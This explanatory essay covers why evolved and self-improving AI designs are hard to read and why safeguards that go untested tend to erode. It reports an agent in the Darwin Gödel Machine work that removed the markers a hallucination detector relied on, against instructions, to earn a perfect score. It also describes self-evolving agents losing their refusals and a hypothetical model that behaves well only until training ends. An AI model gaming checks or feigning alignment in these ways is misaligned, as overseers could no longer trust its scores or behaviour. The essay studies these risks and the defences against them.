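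The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, the best candidate's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

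Thompson and a colleague later studied the mechanism further. They found that the circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and stays inactive for the rest of the pulse, which lasts 50 or 500 microseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output is correct for its length. Something must store information about the length during the pulse, but they could not find out what. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. Their best guess was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

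They did work out how the rest of the circuit turns this tiny effect into a clean output. The unconnected cells all lie along a path where timing is critical, and seem to fine-tune its delays. They also showed that the circuit returns to the same fixed state whenever the input goes high, so it is very unlikely to start behaving differently after hours of normal operation. This would matter more than the missing capacitance to an engineer who wanted to use the circuit.

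### What makes a product hard to read

Designing this circuit on paper would have required equations for every electrical interaction in the chip. Thompson explains that human designers avoid this by splitting a system into parts, restricting how the parts affect one another, and then doing the same inside each part. If 32 cells can all affect each other, a reader has 496 pairs to consider. If the cells are grouped into four modules of eight, with one link between each pair of modules, the reader has 118. This reduction doesn't help a genetic algorithm, because it doesn't need to analyse the design, and neither the score nor the encoding favoured modules.

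Selection also keeps candidates that rely on incidental effects. The chip's makers intended each cell to act as a logic gate, and digital designers follow rules that keep it acting like one, such as allowing feedback only on clock ticks. Without those rules, the cells behaved as the analogue amplifiers they physically are. The 1,800 bits record the candidate completely, but a logic diagram drawn from them omits the analogue behaviour that makes the circuit work.

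Evolved designs can also contain parts they don't need. Thompson could fix the logic of the other 68 cells without changing the circuit's behaviour, and Lion's developers could delete a hyperbolic cosine that the evolved program never used. Removing such parts does not raise the score, so selection does little to clear them away.

Selection somewhat favours circuits with fewer *working* parts. Mutations in idle cells do no harm, so a circuit that relies on fewer cells has more undamaged offspring. If any change to a working cell does damage, about 42 per cent of offspring are undamaged when the circuit relies on 32 cells, compared with 7 per cent when it relies on all 100. Thompson thought this might explain why the working core was so small, but it gives no reason to expect the core to be tidy.

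### The mortgage example

Opacity is mostly a nuisance in a circuit that tells two tones apart, but it can do real harm elsewhere. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) gives the example of a bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank withholds the applicants' race from the algorithm, but approvals of black applicants fall anyway. When investigators submit ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

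They argued that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or a product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it makes its decisions. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, and Bayesian networks, which record how variables depend on one another, are much easier to inspect. An auditor inspecting one of these might discover that the algorithm uses address information, and so penalises people who were born or once lived in poor areas.

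The ten test applications would expose the discrimination in any kind of model, but not its cause, which the bank needs to know to fix it. That part of the argument is sound, but comparing decision trees with directed evolution confuses a representation with a search method. A genetic algorithm can evolve decision trees, and these are as easy to inspect as trees of the same size from any other method. Larger trees are harder to inspect, and one with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints.

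Readable representations may also perform worse. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) says that neural networks usually predict well but are hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but limited in what they can predict. A bank that insists on a readable model might therefore approve more bad loans.

### Design comes with an explanation

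Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) gives a reason why evolved systems and neural networks might both be hard to understand. A designer builds something, reorganises it into parts that are simple to describe, and then builds further with them. Each part therefore comes with what Flint calls a "helpful story", a description that is simple and accurate. For example, a programmer who uses a database needs to know what its rows and tables are, but not how it stores them. Search, in which Flint includes evolution and the training of neural networks, only builds candidates and scores them. Most possible designs are tangled, so a process that does not select for clarity will usually produce a tangled one.

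Flint imagines training a neural network to sort lists of numbers where a single mistake would kill people. However many lists the network had sorted correctly, there would always be longer lists and larger numbers that nobody had tried. To trust it, he would have to take it apart and work out what each piece did. Someone who writes a sorting program by hand works this out while writing it.

A simple explanation added afterwards can be inaccurate. Flint criticises a method that trains a network so that a small decision tree can predict its answers. On one medical task, the tree and the network disagreed in 10 to 15 per cent of cases. Even where they agreed, the tree did not show how the network had reached its answer. He has more sympathy for the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that models must trade accuracy for readability. She argues that a finite set of data usually allows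 many models with nearly the best possible accuracy, and that one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. Her argument is more convincing for credit scores than for recognising images, where nobody has found such a model.

Flint proposed automating design so that it could use as much computation as search does. Others have tried to make search more deliberate. *Intentional design*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, proposes using what researchers learn about a network's insides to steer its training while it is under way.

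The main objections appear in the discussion of an earlier post by Flint, *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*. Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that design was losing badly to search in AI, though he hoped that AI systems might become the designers. Another participant, who was working on an AI design with a legible, hand-written learning algorithm, reported that the safety problems were "still really really hard". After such a system has read a book, it contains knowledge that nobody put in by hand, which makes it more like a product of search. The participant agreed that an opaque learning algorithm would make the problems worse.

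He seems to be right that being able to read the learning algorithm is not enough. Anyone can check the two lines of arithmetic that make up Lion, but people may still be unable to understand a network trained with it.

### Evolved programs that people can read

Christiano's hope has partly come true, since language models now write the changes in evolutionary search. They use ordinary programming languages and often add comments explaining why they made a change. Evolved programs therefore come with something like Flint's helpful stories, but the evaluator only scores the programs, so the stories may be wrong.

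In May 2026, Pelleriti and colleagues released two tools for examining how evolutionary systems produce programs. EvoTrace records their 121 runs, in which four evolutionary systems used five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. It contains 10,672 programs, with their scores, their parents and the prompts that produced them. EvoReplay reconstructs a moment in one of these runs, changes something, and runs it again.

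The researchers sorted the edits into nine types: tuning numbers, refining an existing routine, replacing a core part of the algorithm, adding a component, making the code faster, fixing a bug, removing a part, reorganising the code, and adding or dropping an outside library. A language model labelled every edit, and about two-thirds of the edits had more than one label. A human also labelled a sample of 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched exactly in 74.5 per cent of cases.

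Tuning numbers was the most common type of edit, but the odds of a higher score were 3.6 times as high for edits that changed a library, and about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the code faster or replaced a core part. The library figure is the least reliable because it rests on 104 edits and only the labels for this type failed the human check.

Even when every line of a program is clear, it can be hard to tell which change improved it. In one example, a program for placing points in a triangle made 35 fresh starts, described in a comment as helping it escape from poor solutions. The next version made 25, described in its comment as "balanced". It also gave each start more steps and a lower initial "temperature" (a setting that controls how freely the program explores), and dropped the final phase. The score rose, but the comments, though sensible-sounding, don't help a reader tell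 which of the changes was responsible.

The score gain from even a single-purpose edit can be misleading. In one of the study's examples, an edit moved a definition earlier in the file without changing the algorithm, and the score rose by 9,248. In another example from the same contest problem, an edit added a new operation to the program's search and retuned some numbers, and the score rose by 9,252. Moving a definition can make a program compile when it previously did not. The nearly identical gains suggest that the parent program had failed in both cases and that the new operation contributed little.

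A third example, labelled an efficiency gain, raised the score by about 9.2 × 10^18. That is roughly the largest number a standard 64-bit integer can hold, so the parent had probably received a placeholder score for failing. If many parents failed this way, each edit type's success rate partly measures how often it repairs a broken program.

### Going in circles

About 30 per cent of added lines restored ones that had been deleted, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The restored lines had typically been missing for only five iterations. In one run, 0.99988 replaced a setting of 0.99992, which then came back, disappeared again, and came back again. Someone reading the final program might take 0.99992 for the result of careful refinement.

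Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the 30 per cent figure also counts lines restored with different numbers and changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact copies may therefore be lower.

The researchers also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost always wrote a working program, but hardly ever the same one. The typical replacement reached 76 per cent of the original score. We should expect some drop, because the originals were record-setters and had probably been lucky. Much of the success evidently came from the prompt and the model, and the details specific to the winning program may matter less than they seem to.

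### Tuned numbers and hidden tests

To find out how much of the progress was just tuning, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and changed only their numbers. A language model picked up to eight settings in each program. An optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values, using earlier results to choose each new one. This improved 22 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse.

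For 15 of the programs, the researchers compared the tuned version with the best program from the entire run. The tuned version matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one run on the triangle problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886.

On these mathematical problems, ordinary tuning could have achieved most of what evolution achieved late in a run. Evolution did produce the structure of the mid-run programs, which the optimiser could not have produced. But a reader who compares the starting program with the final one and credits the score to all the new components is probably wrong about the later ones.

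High scores can also come from *overfitting*, which means doing better on the visible tests without getting better at the task. The contest problems have hidden tests, so Pelleriti and colleagues could check 30 combinations of system and problem for overfitting. The table counts the combinations in which the hidden result rose or fell while the visible score improved. In the rest, the hidden result did not change.

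| System | Cases checked | Better on hidden tests | Worse on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The paper says that two of the four systems overfitted in at least 30 per cent of cases, but by its own counts three did. Six of the nine declines were slight, at less than 70 points on the contest's rating scale, while the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

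Reading a program is of limited help here. A reader can see that it uses a threshold of 30, for example, but can only find out through more tests whether 30 is a good value in general or merely suits the visible tests.

### Evolution or representation?

Evolution produced both Thompson's circuit and the program that people simplified into Lion, but the two results differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. The circuit was represented by a physical chip, with all its electrical side effects, while Lion was represented by a short list of mathematical operations that researchers already knew. If Thompson had supplied a clock and allowed only ordinary digital designs, engineers could have used standard methods to analyse any circuit that the same genetic algorithm produced. But the algorithm might have needed more cells or failed to find a working circuit.

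Different methods applied to the same representation give similarly readable results. Evolution strategies and gradient descent can both fine-tune a language model, and both produce billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Evolution's results may be somewhat harder to read, because it adds the random drift that Hoy and colleagues measured. Someone who compared the weights before and after training would mostly see noise.

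Modules can also form without any pressure for them. Flint describes work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced individual connections in networks that classify images. They found parts that detect curves and combine them into circles, and others that assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Gradient descent had produced these parts without any reward for making the networks understandable. Flint still thought in 2020 that decomposing an entire network was a long way off.

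Most of the opacity therefore comes from the representation. This reverses Bostrom and Yudkowsky's ranking for today's evolutionary coding systems, whose products are closer to a decision tree than to a neural network. But the code is readable mainly because the models learned to program from human examples, and the usual score does not reward keeping it readable. In EvoTrace, the typical mathematical program grew by a third during a run, while its number of numerical constants grew by 70 per cent. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve rarely read its programs.

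Evolution makes it easier to study why a product was selected, because a search can keep every ancestor. Thompson and his colleague went back to the first circuit that responded to the tone's frequency and compared it with its parent. The two had identical logic diagrams, so the decisive change lay outside the logic. A developer can also save copies of a neural network during training, but each step of gradient descent changes nearly all the weights a little, so there is rarely a single edit to examine.

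The most direct way to find out what a part contributes is to remove it and score what is left. For a program with 40 parts, this takes 40 evaluations, and trying every pair takes another 780, which is practical if each evaluation is quick. The results can still mislead. When Thompson fixed certain cells in one corner of his circuit, each change lowered the score too little for his program to detect, but together they did obvious damage. Removing a part also shows only its effect on what the tests measure. If no test triggers a safety check, deleting the check leaves the score unchanged, so the check looks like a leftover part with no function.

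## Why safeguards that are not tested tend to disappear

Nobody stops a random mutation from deleting a safety check, whereas a colleague might stop a programmer from deleting one that looks useless. In 2001, Yudkowsky made the loss of untested safeguards the centre of his case against evolving an AI.

### Four premises and a chess player

The argument has four premises:

1. Selection preserves only the features that affect the score.
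2. A safeguard that no test exercises can therefore break without changing which candidates survive.
3. If the safeguard costs something, such as computing time or a profitable move that it forbids, candidates without it score higher and selection removes it.
4. No set of tests covers as many situations as the real world, so part of what a safeguard has to do always goes untested.

If all four hold, blind evolution will eventually destroy whatever part of the safeguard the tests leave out.

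Yudkowsky imagined someone copying a general-purpose AI many times, mutating the copies at random and keeping the ones that play chess best. He expected general ways of thinking to be replaced by ones that work only for chess, because the narrower version would run more efficiently and the tests would not detect what was lost. He expected goals to narrow too. The original AI might want to win only because it wants to reproduce and winners get copied. Those extra reasons don't improve its play, so he expected any set of goals to collapse into the simplest one that works, which is to win at chess. A goal of not harming people would presumably vanish too, because chess moves don't harm anyone and the tests would therefore never select for it.

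Yudkowsky thought many people were wrong to assume that an evolved AI would want to survive and reproduce, as animals do. An AI evolved to play chess would develop an instinct for protecting its pawns, which are in danger in every game, but not its own memory or code, which no opponent can attack. Candidates could evolve an instinct to protect themselves if the tournament allowed them to destroy one another. He thought that even an unselfish AI could be dangerous, because its goals would depend on tests designed with chess in mind.

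He limited the argument to blind evolution and claimed only that the loss comes eventually. He also described conditions under which directed evolution might be acceptable, though he still preferred to avoid it.

### The rate of decay

Suppose mutation has a 1 per cent chance of breaking an untested safeguard in each generation, and nothing repairs it. The chance that a line of descent still has a working safeguard after *t* generations is 0.99^*t*. This falls to about half after 69 generations and about 0.7 per cent after 500. The table gives the chance for other rates of breakage and numbers of generations.

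| Chance of breaking per generation | After 6 generations | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 94% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 74% | 8% | under 0.001% |

A typical genetic algorithm, as Mitchell describes it, runs for 50 to 500 generations, which is long enough for untested safeguards to decay seriously. In the coding runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the line of descent to the best program was typically four to six steps long. Random decay is a minor threat over so few steps, unless each edit is very likely to do damage.

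A safeguard that lowers the score disappears faster. If candidates without it leave 5 per cent more offspring, they grow from 1 per cent of a large population to half of it in about 94 generations, and to 99 per cent in about 188, even if mutation breaks no further safeguards. Mutation alone, breaking 1 per cent of the intact safeguards each generation, would take about 460 generations to reach 99 per cent. With a bigger advantage, a few generations are enough. The size limit that disappeared from some of the evolved rules for a language model's working memory was a safeguard that lowered the score.

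Testing a safeguard protects it only if breaking it costs enough. Suppose candidates leave offspring in proportion to their scores, a break happens with probability *u* per generation, and each break lowers the score by a fraction *s*. In a large population, the share of candidates with a broken safeguard settles at

*u*/*s*,

as long as *s* is larger than *u*. With *u* at 1 per cent and *s* at 10 per cent, one candidate in ten has a broken safeguard at any time. With *s* at 2 per cent, half of them do. If *s* is 1 per cent or less, the safeguard eventually disappears from the whole population, even though the tests detect every break. A search that keeps only its top scorers reacts to smaller differences than this, in either direction.

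Selection can also remove a tested safeguard if the safeguard lowers performance on other tasks. Suppose it lowers the score on ordinary tasks by 2 per cent, and one test in a hundred fails without it. A candidate without the safeguard gains about 2 per cent on the ordinary tasks and loses about 1 per cent from the failed tests, so selection favours that candidate. Adding a few safety tests to a large benchmark may therefore not be enough to preserve the safeguard.

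### Situations that nobody tested

More tests help less if the safeguard consists of many separate parts. Suppose it has to work in 1,000 kinds of situation, and the tests cover 50 of them thoroughly. In each situation, a different mutation can disable the safeguard, with a 1 per cent chance per generation. After 500 generations, the product still passes every safety test, but the safeguard works in only about six of the 950 untested situations.

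If one mechanism handles all 1,000 situations, any mutation that breaks it shows up in the 50 tested situations, so the tests also protect the other 950. How much a safeguard erodes therefore depends largely on whether it works as one general rule or as a collection of special cases.

Yudkowsky expected evolution to turn general rules into special cases, because a rule that works only in the tests is often simpler or uses fewer resources. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs similarly evolved to stop copying themselves when given the inputs his test environment supplied. But this change also requires a suitable mutation, and a special case may have no advantage if the general rule is short and uses almost no resources.

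### Selecting behaviour does not select goals

A safeguard can also be missing from the start, because the search selected something that only looked like it. For example, engineers might evolve a warehouse robot to stop when a person is near, using a test hall where everyone wears an orange vest. A robot that stops only for orange vests would get the same score as one that stops for people, so selection cannot separate them until a test includes someone without a vest.

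Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly and through relatives. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) points out that no human had an explicit concept of this before the twentieth century. Instead, brains evolved to reward things that tended to go with fitness, such as sugar, fat, sex and status. An animal that likes sweet fruit in autumn doesn't need to know that stored calories will help it survive the winter and breed in spring.

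Once humans could plan, they planned how to get the rewards their brains already sought, and invented sweets and contraception. According to the essay, a creature that cares only about its genetic fitness is possible in principle. But brains sought rewards millions of years before they could represent an idea as abstract as fitness, and adding planning to the existing rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the system around a new goal.

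This is hard to reconcile with the chess example, in which all goals reduce to winning. A real chess player bred this way might instead develop many separate instincts about pawns and open files, each useful for winning, and keep following them even if someone changed the rules. In either case, none of its goals would be about people.

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues stated the problem in general terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a training process that produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They called the task of making that goal match the training objective *inner alignment*, as distinct from choosing a good objective. Their examples included natural selection, which produced humans. They also described a more troubling case, in which a system with a different goal understands that it is in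 training and behaves well until training is over, and so would pass behavioural tests.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied to arguments of this kind in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). Natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, by selecting genomes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each brain then acquired its values within one lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, on data the developers choose. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime the closer comparison. On that comparison, a taste for sweets is hardly a failure of training, since the brain rewards sugar and people come to want it.

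Pope is right that the human case is weak evidence about how often gradient descent goes wrong. How far his reply applies to evolutionary search depends on what the search evolves. A search over reward functions or learning rules, which then train a network, has the same two levels as natural selection, so the human example fits it well. His reply applies better to evolution strategies, which change the network's weights directly, as gradient descent does. If the search only rewrites the software around a trained language model, most of the product's goals come from the model's training. His reply also doesn't address the erosion argument, which is about a system losing something it already had.

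### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One of the systems that Jeff Clune has worked on since proposing AI-generating algorithms is the Darwin Gödel Machine. The name refers to a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change on coding tasks instead. The loop works as follows:

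1. The archive starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code around it. Only the code changes.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent.
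4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents try 200 in total.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. They also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

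The rule for joining the archive protected one ability, editing code. Agents that lost it left no descendants, so the ability survived the whole run. No rule protected caution this way. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, monitored scores and code changes, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. That is reassuring about malicious edits, but this monitoring could easily miss a gradual loss of caution.

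A side experiment shows how a safeguard can disappear when it lowers the score. The model sometimes made up the results of tools it had never used, and the researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, without fixing the underlying problem. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored lower, at 1.67 out of 2. A language model wrote this system's mutations, so they were far from random, and the model could read the instruction. A capable model can identify a safeguard and keep it, but it can also identify removing the safeguard as a way to raise the score.

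### Making more of the agent editable

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have raised scores further, mostly without adding safety to what they select. In Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), *Group-Evolving Agents*, two parents share their code changes and logs before producing offspring. The system ranks possible parents by

coding score × √novelty,

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its nearest neighbours solve. The best agent reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7 for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced about as many agents. An agent that has become careless with private data gets the same rank as before.

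The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by the success of its descendants. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or its method of choosing parents, but other designs let agents rewrite more of the system. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets them edit the procedure that generates new agents. In *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single agent can revise how it chooses parents, what it remembers, its internal tests and even how it decides on revisions. It beat the other search systems on all ten tasks of a programming benchmark.

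Ahmed and colleagues keep the official evaluator fixed, but it measures only task performance. A safety check in the editable part of such a system is no better protected than any other code there, and the agent may remove it as an obstacle to progress.

### Misevolution

None of these results measures whether an agent becomes less safe as it improves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They coined the term *misevolution* for harmful changes that an agent makes to itself without an attacker's involvement, and studied four parts of an agent that can change.

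| What changes | How it changes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow (the steps around the model) | A search keeps the arrangements that solve the most coding problems | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Memory | The agent stores lessons from earlier tasks | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Model weights | The model trains on tasks it generates itself | Safety fell in every model tested |
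| Tools | The agent writes tools and reuses them later | 65.5% of test cases ended unsafely, averaged over eight models |

Only the workflow result involves selection among competing designs, so it is the most direct test of the erosion argument. After 20 rounds, the best workflow asked the model for three separate answers and then combined them or chose among them. This is sensible for ordinary programming, but on a harmful request the last step tended to favour a detailed answer over a harmless one. If the model refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and the three answers are independent, all three are refusals in 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of cases, which is close to the measured 5.6 per cent. The answers were probably not independent, because the model ran with little randomness, so something else in the workflow may have contributed. Refusals could fall without any mutation damaging the model's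 own safeguard, because the new workflow gave the model three chances to comply instead of one. The result comes from one model that refused few requests to begin with.

In the memory experiment, the agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds without competing against other agents. The researchers then gave it its own notes while it handled harmful requests. The fall in refusals overstates the harm, since the agent produced what the harmful request asked for in only 20.6 per cent of cases, up from 0.6 per cent. In another test, a simulated customer-service agent behaved well for more than 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned from that one success to associate refunds with good ratings.

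The figure for tools is different again, because the researchers had no earlier, safer version of the same agents for comparison. Agents wrote tools with security holes or used sound tools carelessly. This shows that agents are careless with tools, but it is weak evidence that they become more careless over time.

### Experience without selection

Later studies confirm that harmless experience can weaken an agent's caution. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models with fixed weights and let the agents store lessons from harmless tasks only. These lessons covered how to complete tasks but not when to stop. The share of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded rose from 37 to 51 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions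 of the same length, the figures were 38 and 17 per cent, so longer prompts were not the cause.

Some of this apparent loss of safety is a gain in competence. The researchers looked at cases in which a stored lesson turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. On household tasks, the lesson had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output in 18 to 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. Before the correction, the agent had been safe only because it could not complete the task.

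*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools with identical assistants that could not. The self-revising assistants failed 43.9 per cent of the safety tests, and the fixed ones failed none. These figures are a poor guide to typical behaviour, because the researchers deliberately searched for tasks on which only the self-revising assistant would fail. Over all the tasks tried during that search, the self-revising assistants failed 32 per cent and the fixed ones 24 per cent, and even this gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary tasks.

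The individual failures are more informative than the rates. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user requested it, when it should have hidden them by default. This saved effort on one task but exposed private information on later ones.

In all these memory and tool experiments, the model's original safeguards were still in its weights, but new text or code overrode them. This damage is easier to undo than if the safeguards themselves had been broken. Shao and colleagues raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent just by telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. Deleting the memory should restore the original behaviour completely, but the agent would also lose whatever else it had learned.

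### Gradient descent erodes safeguards too

Developers who avoid evolutionary methods still face this problem. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three families of models through 500 steps of self-training. Their refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points and levelled off at 70 to 75 per cent. The "evolution" in that title refers to a model learning from its own output, with no population of competing designs.

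Levelling off at 70 per cent is very different from the fall to 0.7 per cent calculated for blind mutation. One likely reason is that gradient descent doesn't make random changes. If a weight has no influence on the training score, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change it unless training includes a rule that shrinks all weights. Blind mutation is as likely to break an unused part as a used one. Safeguards still weaken under gradient descent because the same weights affect many behaviours, so training that improves one can disturb another. Evolution strategies have this problem too, in addition to the random drift that Hoy and colleagues measured.

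Measured safety can fall even when training has not damaged the model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on, without changing the weights, raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes. In one small model, the share rose from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent.

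Training also preserves safeguards when they count towards its objective. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that techniques that stop a model forgetting earlier tasks protected its safety during fine-tuning, even when some of the training data were harmful. The same holds for evolutionary search. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Rosser and Foerster used it to look for safer ways of organising several agents, and improved safety by 79.4 per cent. Latif and colleagues applied evolution strategies to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. After training on only 30 prompts, the model gave fewer unsafe answers and kept most of its mathematical ability. The same language model judged the answers during and after training, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

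## Ways of imposing safety constraints on an evolutionary search

Latif and colleagues made a model safer by including refusals in the fitness score. A builder can also choose a representation in which forbidden designs cannot occur, keep the safeguards outside the part that evolves, or check the candidates after the search. These methods differ in what they guarantee, and a careful builder would combine several.

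### Penalties in the score

The most common method is to subtract points for each violation. Suppose engineers evolve a warehouse robot that must keep to a speed limit near people, and they score it by deliveries per hour.

| Robot | Deliveries per hour | Violations per hour | Score at 2 points per violation | Score at 3 points per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 112 | 5 | 102 | 97 |
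| C | 130 | 5 | 120 | 115 |

With a penalty of 2 points per violation, robot B still beats A despite speeding five times an hour. A penalty of 3 points puts A ahead of B, but the search may later find C, which A beats only if the penalty is above 6 points. The penalty has to exceed the most that any candidate can gain per violation, which nobody knows before the search has run.

Very large penalties can make a search settle too early on a poor design. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) tried a range of penalties on a standard engineering exercise, choosing four dimensions of a welded beam to minimise its cost within five limits on stress, bending and the like. With a weak penalty, 13 of 50 runs found no permitted design in about 40,000 evaluations each. With stronger penalties, every run found one, but the best result was usually more than 50 per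 cent worse than the optimum. The first permitted design to appear scored so much better than the rest that its descendants took over before the search had found any others.

Deb's remedy was to stop trading violations against performance. Selection compares two candidates at a time and follows three rules:

1. A permitted candidate beats a forbidden one.
2. Of two permitted candidates, the one that performs better wins.
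3. Of two forbidden candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Robot A now beats B and C no matter how much they deliver. Deb also added a procedure that keeps the permitted designs different from one another, so that the first one found cannot take over the population. On nine test problems, including the beam, his method repeatedly came closer to the optimum than earlier results had.

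These rules depend on detecting violations. A formula gives the stress in a beam, but a test detects a robot's speeding only if it makes the robot speed. If only one test run in ten reveals B's speeding, B counts as permitted in the other nine and beats A on deliveries. The third rule also needs a measure of how serious a violation is, which is easy to define for excess stress and much harder for bad medical advice.

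A stricter method discards every forbidden candidate and generates a replacement. The lecture slides *Constraint-Handling* (2010) call this the "death penalty" and describe it as easy and computationally efficient. The method is efficient only when permitted candidates are common. If one new candidate in 1,000 is permitted, filling each place in the population takes 1,000 attempts on average, and the search treats candidates that almost meet the constraints the same as those that are far from meeting them.

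### Leaving forbidden designs out of the representation

A constraint built into the representation applies to every candidate in every situation, including those nobody tests. For example, engineers evolving programs to control a robot could end every program with the instruction `min(speed, 2)` and let mutation change only the code before it. No program could then command more than 2 metres per second, so the engineers would not need to test for speeding or penalise it.

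Typed genetic programming can enforce safety constraints by giving every value a type and letting mutation and crossover join only parts whose types match. Suppose a program handles patient records and sends public messages. If the sending function accepts only public text, and no operation turns a record into public text, the search cannot produce a program that sends a record. A grammar similarly limits the search to a set of permitted ways of building a program.

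Restricting programs to a language of permitted steps fails when those steps can add up to a forbidden result. For example, a program could send the message "hello" whenever a patient has a certain disease and send nothing otherwise. It never sends a record, but anyone who knows how it works can infer the diagnosis from whether a message arrives. To prevent this, the language would have to stop private data from affecting whether a message is sent, which would also rule out many useful programs.

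The representation may also describe the physical system inaccurately. A limit on the speed command does not limit the actual speed of a heavily loaded robot rolling down a ramp. Thompson's bit strings could specify only ordinary logic gates, yet his circuit relied on electrical effects that logic diagrams omit.

Designers can prevent evolved programs from deleting files by removing the instruction for it from the programming language. Many safety constraints can't be imposed this way. A neural network's weights, for example, contain no separate instruction for hurting someone that designers could remove.

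### Evolving one part and fixing the rest

Yudkowsky suggested in 2001 that anyone who insisted on evolving an AI should evolve its components separately, each with its own fitness function. The builders would either exclude the goal system from mutation or check three times that it did everything it was designed to do. If a mutated component interfered with the goal system, he expected this to show up as a failure of the component.

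When engineers evolve one component of a system, a safety problem will show up only if the component's tests cover everything the rest of the system needs from it. Suppose a robot has a fixed rule to stop whenever its vision module reports a person, and engineers evolve the module to run faster. If all the test pictures are well lit, a version that misses people in dim light can get a top score. The robot would then fail to stop for people it misses in dim light, even though the stopping rule hasn't changed.

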